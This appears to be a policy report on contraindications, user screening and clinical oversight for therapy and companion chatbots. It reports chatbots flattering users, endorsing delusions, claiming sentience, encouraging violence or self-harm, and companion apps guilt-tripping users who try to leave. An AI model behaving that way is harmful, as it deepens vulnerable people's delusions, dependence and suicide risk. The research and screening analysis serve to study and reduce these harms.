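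Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less, and were more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, and people may well talk for longer when they are lonely. The randomised comparisons are more reliable. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended conversation, but also less dependent on the chatbot, which doesn't fit a simple account of intimacy causing dependence.

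Some traits that the team measured at the start predicted worse results, after allowing for people's initial scores:

| Trait at the start | Result after four weeks |
|---|---|
| Stronger tendency to become attached to other people | More loneliness |
| Tendency to avoid one's own emotions | More loneliness |
| Earlier use of companion chatbots | More emotional dependence and more problematic use |
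| Older age | More emotional dependence |
| Being a woman | Less time socialising than men |

This list doesn't justify a set of contraindications. The team describes the analyses as exploratory, and a search through many traits will turn up some links by chance. A more basic problem is that the trial had no chatbot-free group, so it can't show whether a trait predicts a worse result with the chatbot than without it. A man who avoids his emotions might have become lonelier during those four weeks anyway.

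Longer studies have not resolved this. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still heavily engaged with their chatbots had lower well-being, and spending less time with others in person accounted for most of this link. Initial chatbot use had no direct link with later well-being. A clinician who asked about chatbot use at a first appointment would therefore learn little about how the patient would feel a year later, and might learn more by asking again.

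Zhang's team measured continued use, time with other people and later well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the order of events is uncertain. Chatbots may have replaced friends, or people who had lost touch with friends may have kept using chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

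*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a controlled trial in which a chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the study, word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion. These results don't rule out dependence in a minority of users. The same paper describes an audit in which five of six companion apps used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, when users tried to say goodbye.

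Isolation is an especially awkward contraindication because some isolated people may benefit the most from conversational AI. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a survey of Japanese adults in which the link between using an AI companion and higher well-being was strongest among the loneliest. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports a similar pattern in Guangzhou, where older people who used AI for companionship were less lonely, particularly if they had few human connections. But among these users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier.

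Other studies are less encouraging. *Beyond Her* (2026) reports that nearly 44% of vulnerable users of role-play companions had lower and more volatile emotional states during and after use. Some mildly distressed users felt better on the day and then worse after they stopped. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites an analysis of social media posts that found increases in several kinds of distressed expression among people who used AI companions. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, considers dependence documented in some subgroups but finds no estimate of how much dependence chatbots cause in the population. On this evidence, barring all lonely people from companions could easily hurt more of them than it helped.

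### Delusions and the question of cause

In most published cases of chatbot-related delusions, the chatbot's influence is hard to separate from the illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who arrived at an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. The chatbot appeared to have reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but his doctors attributed the episode to a substance.

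*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis who had improved little after six weeks of medication. During those weeks he had become secretive and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. He was already ill by then, so this chatbot use can't have started the episode. It may have helped to keep the episode going, or he may have withdrawn to the chatbot because he was still unwell.

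Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and misspellings of "ChatGPT". They found 181 notes about 126 patients, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of these patients, most often by worsening delusions (11 patients).

That is about one patient in 1,400, but it can't serve as an estimate of risk because the researchers did not know how many of the 54,000 used chatbots, and clinicians probably record chatbot use mainly when it worries them. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, believes many more cases went unrecorded, and advises caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Aarhus University's *New research* adds that some patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, for example to understand their symptoms. The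 study included only psychiatric patients, so it offers no comparison with other users.

Chat logs record what the chatbots wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to chatbots. A "delusional spiral" is a run of conversations in which the user's and the chatbot's messages build on each other and carry the user further from reality. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within its next few messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

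In the same logs, users sent 82 messages about violence towards others, and the chatbot encouraged the violent thoughts in a third of cases. The paper also gives this figure as 17%, which looks like a mix-up with the share in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

These logs are strong evidence that chatbots have taken part in delusions, but they provide almost no evidence about who is at risk. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, only four gave their age or sex, and there was no comparison group. In keeping with these limits, Stanford University's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a later brief by four of the researchers, mostly recommends changing and testing the chatbots, for instance by stopping them from flattering users excessively or forming romantic relationships with them.

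*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models would do the same by giving them passages from 18 people's real conversations. In those passages, 86.2% of the original chatbots' replies contained delusional content, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be conscious, compared with 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies.

Part of that drop occurred because the researchers deliberately chose harmful passages, so almost any second attempt would look better. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, scored 50.3% when they ran it again, which makes that the fairer comparison for GPT-5.4. The improvement is still large, but not every model showed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1% and a version of Grok 4.20 about 70%.

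When the researchers added 350 earlier messages before the passage, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Audits that stop after 10 or 20 turns may therefore miss some of the danger to people who talk to a chatbot for months.

None of this shows that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. To show that, researchers would have to follow healthy people who use chatbots and compare them with similar people who don't. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and argues that the existing evidence can't show that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. In some cases, the chatbot use probably coincided with the illness without contributing to it. A man who is becoming manic sleeps less and talks more, so he would send more messages at 3 a.m. even if the replies had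 no effect on him.

The claim that chatbots can worsen psychosis is more plausible than the review's caution might suggest. Transcripts show chatbots agreeing with real people's delusions, clinicians have seen patients deteriorate while using them, and agreeing with a delusion could obviously strengthen it. This evidence falls short of proof, but a contraindication doesn't depend on knowing how an illness began. A doctor advising a woman with schizophrenia needs to know whether she is likely to do worse with a companion chatbot than without it. A relapse could be devastating for her, and the main trial of a therapy chatbot excluded people with active psychosis, so it shows no benefit for her to weigh against the risk. Moderate evidence of harm may therefore be enough to justify caution.

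### Suicide and eating disorders

A suicidal person can be at higher risk even if the chatbot treats everyone alike, because the same bad reply can do them far more damage. In the chat logs from the Stanford-led study, users sent 69 messages that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. These figures come from people who had already reported harm, so they are probably worse than the average for suicidal users.

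Products differ in whether their replies get worse as a person moves from thinking about suicide to planning it. In the audit by Liao and colleagues, Replika's harmful behaviours rose from 6.0 to 18.0 per conversation when the simulated user began to plan, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. Even if the software that judged the replies reacted more strongly to explicit messages, that wouldn't explain why the count rose for one product and fell for the other.

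*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, finds that chatbots have become much better at answering a simulated teenager who says outright that they want to die. Young people, however, often talk about suicide indirectly. The review also describes a test with a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm, in which 44% of responses were harmful and one included a step-by-step suicide plan. Deaths after long conversations with chatbots have led to lawsuits, but neither these cases nor the tests can show whether suicidal people who use chatbots are more likely to die than those who don't. Some may feel better after talking to a chatbot and wait for the crisis to pass.

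There is much less evidence about eating disorders. The Danish records included a few patients whose eating disorder may have worsened. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues posed as fictional adolescents and asked chatbots about eating, weight and appearance. The answers included some supportive information and some that could cause problems. Jacobson says developers should separately track the risk of reinforcing harmful weight loss. But concerns about weight eased somewhat in his Therabot trial, so it is too early to assume that every chatbot is bad for people at risk of an eating disorder.

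The last column of the table below matters most for a contraindication, and it is where the evidence is thinnest.

| Group | Main evidence | Strength | Does the risk differ from other users'? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with psychosis | Case reports, health records, chat logs, and an audit that included healthy simulated users | Moderate for worsening, weak for causing the illness | Probably higher, but it depends on the product |
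| People with mania | The same audit and a few clinical cases | Weak to moderate | Probably higher |
| Suicidal people | Audits, chat logs and OpenAI's estimates | Strong that some chatbots reply unsafely, weak on whether more people die | A bad reply can do more damage, but the effect on outcomes is unknown |
| People with eating disorders | A few health records and tests with fictional adolescents | Weak | Unknown |
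| Adolescents | Audits, and one study that followed adolescents over time | Strong for unsafe replies from companions, weak for lasting harm | Plausibly higher, but poorly tested against adults |
| Heavy users | A four-week trial and a one-year survey | Moderate for a link with loneliness and dependence, weak for cause | Worse off on average, perhaps for other reasons |
| Isolated users | Mostly surveys | Weak and contradictory | Unclear, and some may benefit more than other users |

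## Writing contraindications and screening users for them

Companies already write contraindications for therapeutic software. Some are based on how the treatment affects patients, while others only repeat a trial's entry rules. Anyone drafting a list for a chatbot needs to distinguish between the two, then identify which of a very large number of users the list applies to.

### Where existing exclusions come from

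Somryst, Pear Therapeutics' insomnia app, has the best-reasoned list of contraindications. The app limits the time patients spend in bed so that they sleep more soundly, which leaves them short of sleep at first. Pear's *Clinician Information Brief Summary Instructions* (2021) therefore excludes people with "any disorder exacerbated by sleep restriction", such as bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. It also excludes people with epilepsy or untreated sleep apnoea, pregnant women, and anyone at high risk of falls. Lost sleep can trigger mania or seizures, so Pear had good reason to exclude these patients without waiting for evidence that the app had harmed them.

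reSET has the exclusion that comes closest to resting on observed harm. In its trial, people whose main drug was an opioid did worse with the app than with ordinary treatment, and the difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The FDA's wording is milder than that result. According to the decision summary on Innolitics, reSET "was not demonstrated to be effective" for these patients, which would also be true if the app had made no difference to them.

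The same summary restricts reSET for a different reason. The trial left out people in opioid treatment programmes because ordinary care there differs too much from care elsewhere. The FDA had no data on them, so the authorised use excludes anyone taking opioid replacement medication. The exclusion is not evidence that the app would harm them. Pear's later app, reSET-O, is for people taking one of these medications.

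Rejoyn's age limits also follow its trial, though not consistently. Participants were aged 22 to 64, but the FDA cleared the app for everyone aged 22 and over. Somryst has the same minimum age. US device law treats patients up to the age of 21 as children, which is a more likely reason for the minimum than young people's vulnerability to phone addiction, the explanation suggested in The Carlat Report's *A Prescription App for Insomnia*.

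Otsuka excluded people with a lifetime history of psychotic or bipolar disorder, and those at significant risk of suicide, from the Rejoyn trial, according to *Inside Rejoyn*. In the safety information in its Rejoyn brochure, the company warns that the app "does not monitor the patient's symptoms or clinical status" and tells patients who think of harming themselves to contact a professional, call 911 or go to an emergency room. This warning covers what to do during treatment but doesn't tell doctors whom to exclude at the start.

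German companies sell similar depression apps with different exclusions. Selfapy (2025) excludes people with bipolar disorder, schizophrenia and related disorders, drug or alcohol dependence, "acutely suicidal or self-harming tendencies" (in translation), or a severe depressive episode. In *Infoblatt Fachkreise* (2026), a leaflet for clinicians about the app deprexis, GAIA lists much the same exclusions for psychosis, bipolar disorder and acute suicidality, but invites doctors to prescribe the app for severe depression. deprexis' English page, *Do you still have questions?*, describes the app as "not suitable for certain severe mental health conditions" but does not include severe depression among its examples.

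Other German apps also differ on whether they accept people with severe depression. edupression.com stops at moderate depression and elona explore includes severe cases, according to *Übersicht der Charakteristika der für das Indikationsgebiet Depression gelisteten Anwendungen* (2025), a table of the depression apps on the official list. GAIA has more evidence than most for its wider claim, because it can cite a randomised trial of deprexis in people with severe symptoms. The pooled trials of unguided internet therapy also showed no sign that severely depressed people benefited less. Severe depression may therefore belong on a product's list of contraindications only until someone has tested the product in severely depressed people.

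Selfapy's list also shows how easily a list of diagnosis codes can leave one out. It includes a single severe episode of depression, with or without psychotic symptoms, and a recurrent severe episode with psychotic symptoms, but not a recurrent severe episode without them. A woman in her second severe episode, without psychotic symptoms, won't find her diagnosis among the contraindications, even though the app is intended for mild to moderate depression.

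| Exclusion | Basis | What could justify lifting it |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder (Somryst) | Mechanism: lost sleep can trigger mania | A version that doesn't restrict sleep |
| Opioids as the main drug (reSET) | Worse results in one subgroup of a trial | A larger trial in this group |
| Opioid replacement medication (reSET) | Trial entry criteria | A trial that admits these patients |
| Ages 18 to 21 (Rejoyn) | Trial entry criteria, and probably the legal definition of a child | Data on this age group |

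### Absolute and relative contraindications

Doctors distinguish absolute contraindications, which rule a treatment out, from relative ones. With a relative contraindication, the treatment is usually a bad idea, but a doctor may still choose it for a particular patient and take extra care. If nobody supervises a chatbot's use, that choice falls to the user, who may be the person least able to make it. A relative contraindication for software therefore amounts to requiring a clinician to decide whether the people it covers can use it.

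A company can also exclude people from only part of a product. The insomnia app somnio has users restrict their sleep, much as Somryst does. somnio's *Instructions for use* (2023) excludes people with epilepsy or bipolar disorder from sleep restriction, but excludes people from the whole app only if they are in an acute mental health crisis. Similarly, a chatbot might keep the exercises on everyday worries for a user with bipolar disorder but switch off romantic role play, or refuse to help plan large purchases in the middle of the night.

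The draft below is for a generative chatbot that offers cognitive behavioural therapy to adults with mild or moderate depression or anxiety, with no clinician reading the conversations. "Absolute" means the person should not use the chatbot without supervision. "Relative" means they should use it only if a clinician who knows them agrees and stays involved.

| Condition | Type | Reason | Evidence of extra risk |
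|---|---|---|---|
| Current psychosis | Absolute | The chatbot may agree with a delusion and strengthen it | Moderate |
| Current mania | Absolute | The chatbot may encourage risky plans, and the person may not recognise the episode | Weak to moderate |
| Suicidal intent or a plan | Absolute | The person needs someone who can act, and one bad reply could do great damage | Strong for unsafe replies from some products, weak for deaths |
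| Past psychosis or bipolar disorder, now stable | Relative | A relapse may begin between appointments | Weak, mostly inferred from current episodes |
| Suicidal thoughts without intent | Relative | Thoughts can turn into a plan during treatment | Weak |
| Anorexia, or rapid weight loss | Relative | The chatbot may support harmful dieting, and the body needs checking | Weak |
| Age under 18 | Relative | Replies to teenagers are often unsafe, and the product is for adults | Strong for unsafe replies from companions, weak for lasting harm |
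| New symptoms that no doctor has examined | Precaution | A physical illness may be the cause | Mechanism only |

There is too little evidence to settle several of these entries. Suicidal thoughts without intent are the hardest to classify because they are a common symptom of depression. An absolute exclusion would turn away many of the people the chatbot is meant to treat, but having no exclusion would leave them with software that may not detect when the thoughts become a plan. A relative contraindication seems better, though it requires many clinicians.

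The eating disorder entry is narrow because an eating disorder isn't in itself a reason to keep someone away from self-help software. Selfapy's authorised uses, for example, include bulimia and binge eating disorder. Anorexia is different because starvation can kill, and a chatbot can't weigh a patient or check her heart.

The last entry, medical conditions that mimic mental ones, comes from Scott's list of hazards. An overactive thyroid, for example, can feel like anxiety. The risk is small for a person with long-standing worries whose doctor has already checked for a medical cause, but a 60-year-old who has become confused over the past week should see a doctor first.

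The list omits loneliness because some lonely people may benefit more than others, and heavy use because it is something to watch for after a person has started. Drug or alcohol dependence is harder to decide. Selfapy excludes people who have it, but there is almost no evidence about how they fare with generative chatbots, so listing it would be only a precaution.

The list of contraindications would also vary by product. Audits with simulated patients found large differences in how chatbots reply to people with psychosis. If a company's chatbot reliably declined to support delusions over hundreds of messages, the company would have a reasonable case for changing current psychosis from an absolute to a relative contraindication. It would still need a trial with real patients before removing psychosis from the list.

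### When the people excluded have nowhere else to go

The obvious objection to this list is that it excludes the sickest people. A man with schizophrenia who lives hours from a psychiatrist may have nobody to talk to, and if the rule requires a clinician's agreement and he has no clinician, he can't use the chatbot either. A mildly anxious office worker with good insurance can still use it freely.

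Whether the complaint succeeds depends on what the exclusion is meant to prevent. If the chatbot would make the man's delusions worse than they would be with no help at all, his lack of alternatives is a reason to find him care, but it doesn't make the chatbot any better for him. If the chatbot would help him a little, though much less than a psychiatrist would, excluding him makes sense only if he can actually see a psychiatrist, because otherwise he loses the little help he had.

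Companies don't always separate these two situations. Selfapy's exclusion of severe depression may well be the second kind, since severely depressed people seem to gain from unguided courses, though a human guide would help them more. If so, a severely depressed person on a long waiting list should probably have the app in the meantime. Current psychosis looks more like the first kind, because the chatbot could plausibly do harm and there is no good evidence that it helps.

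The complaint is stronger as a criticism of research. Companies exclude people with psychosis from trials because nobody knows whether the treatment is safe for them, then exclude them from the product because the trials contain no data on them, and this can continue indefinitely. The maker of Motivista, the app for schizophrenia, broke this cycle by testing it on stable patients whose own doctors were treating them. A regulator could ask makers of therapy chatbots for a similar supervised study, and treat any exclusion based only on trial entry criteria as temporary.

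### Finding the people on the list

Prescription rules rely on a clinician's interview to screen patients, but the interview may be brief. According to The Carlat Report, someone who wanted Somryst without seeing their own doctor could go to a telemedicine provider under contract to Pear, who checked for insomnia and for contraindications. Otsuka's brochure describes a similar online consultation for Rejoyn, for $29. A clinician who has never met the patient, and who sees them because they want the product, is a weaker safeguard than one who already knows about their last manic episode.

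Ordinary clinical judgement also has limited accuracy. In 2009 Alex Mitchell, Amol Vaze and Sanjay Rao pooled studies of how well family doctors recognised depression without a questionnaire. The doctors identified about half of the patients who had depression, and wrongly diagnosed it in about a fifth of those who didn't. A structured interview by a specialist should be more accurate, but it takes longer and specialists are scarce.

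Questionnaires are a cheaper way to screen users. In 2019 Brooke Levis, Andrea Benedetti and Brett Thombs pooled data on the accuracy of the PHQ-9, the depression questionnaire used in several chatbot trials. They found that a cutoff score of 10 correctly identified 88% of people with major depression and 85% of those without it. The PHQ-9 performs well, but it is of limited use for finding contraindications because it detects depression, the condition the chatbot is meant to treat. A high score might suggest that someone should have a guide, but it would not reveal psychosis or past mania.

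The Mood Disorder Questionnaire screens for mania by asking about past periods of symptoms such as unusual energy, talkativeness and spending. Robert Hirschfeld and colleagues first tested it on psychiatric outpatients in 2000, and it identified 73% of those with bipolar disorder. When they tested it in the general population three years later, it identified only 28%. Chatbot users probably fall between these groups, so a company that applied the 73% figure to its own users could be missing far more people than it thought.

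The ninth question on the PHQ-9 is more useful for the draft list because it asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. The short version of the Columbia scale goes further, covering, in order, a wish to be dead, suicidal thoughts, a possible method, intent, a plan and recent suicidal behaviour. This matches the list's distinction between thoughts and intent quite well. But the scale depends on honest answers, and a person who learns that "yes" will lock them out of the chatbot has a reason to answer "no".

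Self-screening also relies on honesty. Some drugs are sold over the counter in the United States because companies showed that people could tell from the packaging whether the drug was right for them. In 2008, Daniel Grossman and colleagues gave 1,271 women in El Paso, Texas, a checklist of reasons not to take the combined contraceptive pill, and a nurse practitioner then assessed each woman. The checklist identified 83% of the women with a contraindication and correctly cleared 89% of the others.

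Most of the women the screening missed had high blood pressure they didn't know about. This problem is worse with mania and psychosis. People can check their blood pressure on a pharmacy machine, but someone who believes a television presenter is sending him messages will not tick a box marked "delusions".

Software can help with some of this screening. In 2021 Steven Nissen and colleagues, in a study funded by AstraZeneca, had 500 people use a web application to decide whether a non-prescription statin was suitable for them. Their results agreed with a clinician's in 96% of cases. The application asked for facts and worked out the answer, so users didn't have to interpret a label. A chatbot company could similarly ask "Have you ever been in hospital because of your mental health?" instead of "Do you have a psychotic disorder?"

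Existing apps mostly require less of users. Before opening a Selfapy account, people must agree to safety conditions confirming that the product suits their current health. Adults with diagnosed insomnia are supposed to use Sleepio under a professional's supervision, while those who merely sleep badly and are "otherwise healthy" may use it as a self-help tool. Users judge for themselves which group they belong to.

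| Method | What it looks for | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor without a questionnaire | Depression | 50% | 81% |
| PHQ-9, score of 10 or more | Major depression | 88% | 85% |
| Mood Disorder Questionnaire, psychiatric outpatients | Bipolar disorder | 73% | 90% |
| Mood Disorder Questionnaire, general population | Bipolar disorder | 28% | 97% |
| Women's own use of a checklist | Reasons to avoid the combined pill | 83% | 89% |

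Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a method flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the method does not flag. The rows are not ranked, because a method that detects depression well may be useless for detecting mania.

Software can also look for signs of risk in the conversation itself. In 2023, Akshay Swaminathan and colleagues described a system at the telehealth company Cerebral that scanned patients' messages for signs of crisis and passed suspect ones to trained staff. It caught 98% of the crisis messages, and about two-thirds of the messages it flagged were real crises. After Cerebral introduced it, the typical time a crisis message waited for a specialist fell from nine hours to about ten minutes.

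This result is impressive, and the method doesn't require anyone to fill in a form. But most of the authors worked with the company, the patients were already in treatment and writing to people they expected to help them, and accuracy was measured against a reader's judgement of the message. The system looked for crises such as suicidal thoughts or threats of violence, whereas mania may show up only in the timing and length of messages over several nights, and a delusion can look like an ordinary idea until someone checks the facts. A chatbot that fails to recognise a delusion when replying to it could easily fail to flag it as well.

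### How a good screen can be mostly wrong

Even an accurate screen produces many false alarms when the condition is rare. Suppose 100,000 people want to use a chatbot and 1% of them, or 1,000, have a contraindication. The company gives everyone a questionnaire with a sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%, which is better than most of the methods above.

The questionnaire flags 900 of the 1,000 people at risk and misses 100. It also flags 5% of the other 99,000, which is 4,950 people. Of the 5,850 people flagged, only 900, or about 15%, are at risk. This percentage is the questionnaire's positive predictive value.

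If a clinician then interviews everyone the questionnaire flagged, and the interview has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the clinician confirms 810 of the 900 people at risk and wrongly confirms 495 of the 4,950 who are not. The positive predictive value rises to 62%. But the clinician also clears 90 people who are at risk, so the two stages together miss 190.

At half an hour each, the interviews take 2,925 hours. One clinician interviewing 40 hours a week would need about 73 weeks. Screening ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, as of late 2025, once would take 23.4 million hours, or roughly 13,000 clinicians working full-time for a year.

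How common the risk is makes a large difference. The table uses the same questionnaire and the same interview throughout.

| Share of users at risk | Flagged by questionnaire | Truly at risk among those flagged | Truly at risk among those confirmed at interview | At-risk people missed after both stages | Interview hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,085 | 2% | 14% | 19 | 2,543 |
| 1% | 5,850 | 15% | 62% | 190 | 2,925 |
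| 5% | 9,250 | 49% | 90% | 950 | 4,625 |
| 10% | 13,500 | 67% | 95% | 1,900 | 6,750 |

If 0.1% of users are at risk, then even after a screening test and a clinician's interview, six out of seven people judged to be at risk are not. The rate is similar for a general assistant screening for suicidal plans, since OpenAI found signs of explicit planning or intent in 0.15% of its weekly users. If 10% are at risk, as might be true of a product that people reach through a psychiatric clinic, the test and interview work well together. Screening therefore makes far more sense for a chatbot sold to patients than for one that everybody uses.

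The interviews may be less accurate than assumed. If the clinicians did only as well as the family doctors who looked for depression, they would confirm 450 of the 900 at-risk people and clear the other 450. They would also confirm about 940 people who were not at risk. The positive predictive value would be 32%, and the two stages together would miss 550 of the original 1,000 at-risk people.

A company could also set a stricter threshold for the questionnaire. If this raised specificity to 99% and lowered sensitivity to 70%, the questionnaire would flag 700 people correctly and 990 wrongly. The interviews would take only 845 hours, but 300 people at risk would get through without seeing a clinician. Which threshold is better depends on what happens to people who are flagged. The looser threshold's 4,950 false alarms would do little damage if flagged people only got an extra question, but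 would wrongly turn away 4,950 people if being flagged meant losing access.

### Why predicting suicide is harder still

These calculations apply to finding people at risk now. Predicting who will later die by suicide is much harder, because so few people do. In 2019 Bradley Belsher and colleagues reviewed 64 statistical models that predicted suicide attempts or deaths. Most were good at ranking people by risk, but for deaths, the positive predictive value of most models was 1% or less, so at least 99 of every 100 people they flagged did not die by suicide in the period studied.

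Simple questions have the same problem. Gregory Simon and colleagues followed more than 84,000 outpatients who had filled in the PHQ-9. Among those who reported thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day, 4% attempted suicide within a year, ten times the rate among those who reported no such thoughts. The question helps identify people at higher risk, but 96% of those with the most frequent thoughts made no recorded attempt.

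A reassuring answer can also be misleading. Scott Simpson and colleagues studied more than 92,000 emergency department patients who had been assessed with the Columbia screener, 11 of whom died by suicide within 30 days. The screener had flagged only about 18% of those who died. That figure is very rough because there were so few deaths, but it is a reason not to treat a negative screen as proof of safety.

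A contraindication doesn't require this kind of prediction. If a man writes that he has bought a rope and intends to use it tonight, he needs help whether or not a model would have rated him likely to die. The research is a reason to respond to what people say about their present state, and to be wary of any rule that bars them from a chatbot for months because of a risk score.

### Risk that appears after the first screen

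Screening at sign-up can't detect a risk that develops later. Otsuka tried to exclude people at significant risk of suicide from the Rejoyn trial. Even so, during the six weeks of treatment, 6 of the 187 people using Rejoyn and 9 of the 186 using the sham app reported suicidality that the researchers considered clinically important, according to the clearance summary on Innolitics. That is about one person in 25 across the two groups. The rate was no higher with Rejoyn than with the sham, so there is no sign that the app caused the suicidality.

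The researchers found out because they called or met each participant remotely every week. Ordinary Rejoyn patients don't get these check-ins by default, though they can sign up for support calls from a nurse. A product's good safety record in a trial may therefore be partly due to contact that its buyers won't get. Somryst's instructions partly address this problem, since patients are supposed to consult their clinician if daytime sleepiness lasts more than a few weeks. At Selfapy, psychologists monitor how people use the app throughout the course.

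A chatbot could check for new risk in every conversation, but false alarms add up. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of safe users each week. If the errors fell on people at random, 93% of safe users would have at least one false alarm within a year. Keeping that share to about 5% would require a weekly error rate of about 0.1%. In practice, the errors would tend to fall on the same people, perhaps those who write crime fiction or joke about death, so a smaller share of users would be flagged.

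For this reason, when software flags a user, the chatbot should usually ask a question before restricting use. It could ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide, and bring in a person if the answer is yes or remains unclear. Scott suggests that developers decide in advance when to refer someone to 988, the American crisis line, and when to notify a therapist. The chatbot should not end the conversation at the first flag, because the user may not have told anyone else.

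The response also has to fit the risk. A user who becomes suicidal needs help from a person within minutes. Someone who has slept three hours a night for a week and is full of plans may be glad to talk and see nothing wrong, so a crisis number would be of little use to her. It would help her more if the chatbot stopped assisting with the plans and alerted a clinician or relative she had named while well.

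## Choosing how much clinical oversight to require, and when to change it

Flagging a user protects them only if it leads to some action. The company could show the user a warning, or a clinician could take charge of the treatment. Medicine already uses several arrangements between those two, and legislators can choose different ones for different products or groups of users.

### From a warning to a ban

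A warning is the weakest option. The company displays a notice that the chatbot is not a therapist and that some people, such as those with psychosis, should not use it. Anyone can still use the chatbot, and the notice helps only those who realise it applies to them.

With self-screening, users answer questions before they start, and the software refuses or redirects anyone with a contraindication. Users can't scroll past it, but it still depends on honest answers.

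Under human review, software scans conversations and passes the worrying ones to staff. Chase Chick, chief executive of Gray Sky AI, told the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about an app of this kind, in which a licensed counsellor steps in when a conversation suggests abuse or a risk of harm (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025). A committee member asked what would stop companies from hiring too few counsellors. Chick replied that the rules should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users.

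At the rate seen in the Therabot trial, 100,000 users would need about 26,000 interventions in eight weeks. If each took 15 minutes, about 20 full-time staff could handle them, before allowing for nights, weekends and false alarms. But Jacobson's team knew when to step in only because it read every message. Reading the 26 million messages these users would send, at ten seconds each, would take about 225 people, so human review is affordable at this scale only if software can find the conversations that need it.

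In a supervised service, a clinician follows every patient, as Limbic's clinicians do with Unpacked. A prescription requires a clinician's approval at the start but may require no further oversight.

A restricted programme adds registration. The FDA allows the sale of esketamine, a nasal spray for depression, under such a programme. Only certified clinics may give it, outpatients must enrol, and staff must watch each patient for at least two hours after a dose. A programme for a chatbot could register clinics and patients and record how each patient fared. It would then show how many psychiatric patients used a chatbot and came to no harm, a number missing from the Danish health records.

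The strongest option is prohibition, which Illinois has chosen for therapy that no licensed professional conducts.

| Option | Confirms a diagnosis | Excludes people at risk | Sets dose and duration | Provides follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | No | Only if they heed it | Can advise | No |
| Self-screening | No, unless it asks for proof | Yes, if they answer honestly | Software can set limits | Only if it repeats the questions |
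| Human review of flagged conversations | No | After a risk appears | No | For flagged users |
| Supervised service | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prescription | Yes | At the start | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Restricted programme | Yes | Yes, with records | Yes | Yes, with records |
| Prohibition | No | Excludes everyone | No | No |

The table lists products roughly from easiest to hardest to obtain, which isn't necessarily the order of least to most protection. A woman who becomes suicidal in the fifth week of treatment may be safer with an app that anyone can download, if staff review flagged conversations, than with a prescribed app that nobody monitors. Legislators who assume that requiring a prescription is the next step up from self-screening could make the app harder to get without ensuring that anyone monitors the patients who use it.

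### A model from the pharmacy

In December 2024 the FDA issued a rule for drugs that people can't use safely from the label alone, but could use without a doctor if they first met another requirement. The agency calls this requirement an additional condition for nonprescription use. For example, a maker might require buyers to pass a questionnaire on an app before a pharmacy sells them the drug. The maker must show the FDA that the label is not enough and that the condition makes up for what the label lacks, and must report failures to apply the condition.

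A company can sell the same drug by prescription and, to people who pass a questionnaire, without one. Someone who fails the questionnaire can still see a doctor, who may decide the drug is right for them. This arrangement fits relative contraindications well, because most users could start at once and only those with a complication would need a clinician.

The rule covers drugs, not devices, though the FDA could probably do something similar for software by writing the condition into the special controls for a new device class. The condition could have helped with EndeavorOTC, whose buyers are supposed to have a measurable attention problem, because Akili's app could have tested their attention before charging them.

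A chatbot could also apply the condition repeatedly, asking its questions every month and pausing the treatment until the user answers, whereas a pharmacy checks a buyer only at the till. For a depression chatbot, the company could ask for a code from a clinic to confirm the diagnosis, much as German insurers ask for proof. These checks would not detect a manic user who feels wonderful and answers accordingly, so the condition works best for facts that people know about themselves and have no reason to hide.

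### What the FDA's advisers would accept

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical product that the agency asked the committee to consider on 6 November 2025. The agency then asked how the committee's advice would change as the clinician's role shrank. In the initial case, a patient with major depression is tearful at times because of growing stress and has repeatedly refused therapy, but is willing to try software. A health care provider prescribes a chatbot built on a large language model and intended for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy. The patient uses it alone at home.

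The committee thought the software could help patients earlier, especially in rural areas, and track how they responded. Members also worried that it might miss signs of danger, invent advice, or change its behaviour over time.

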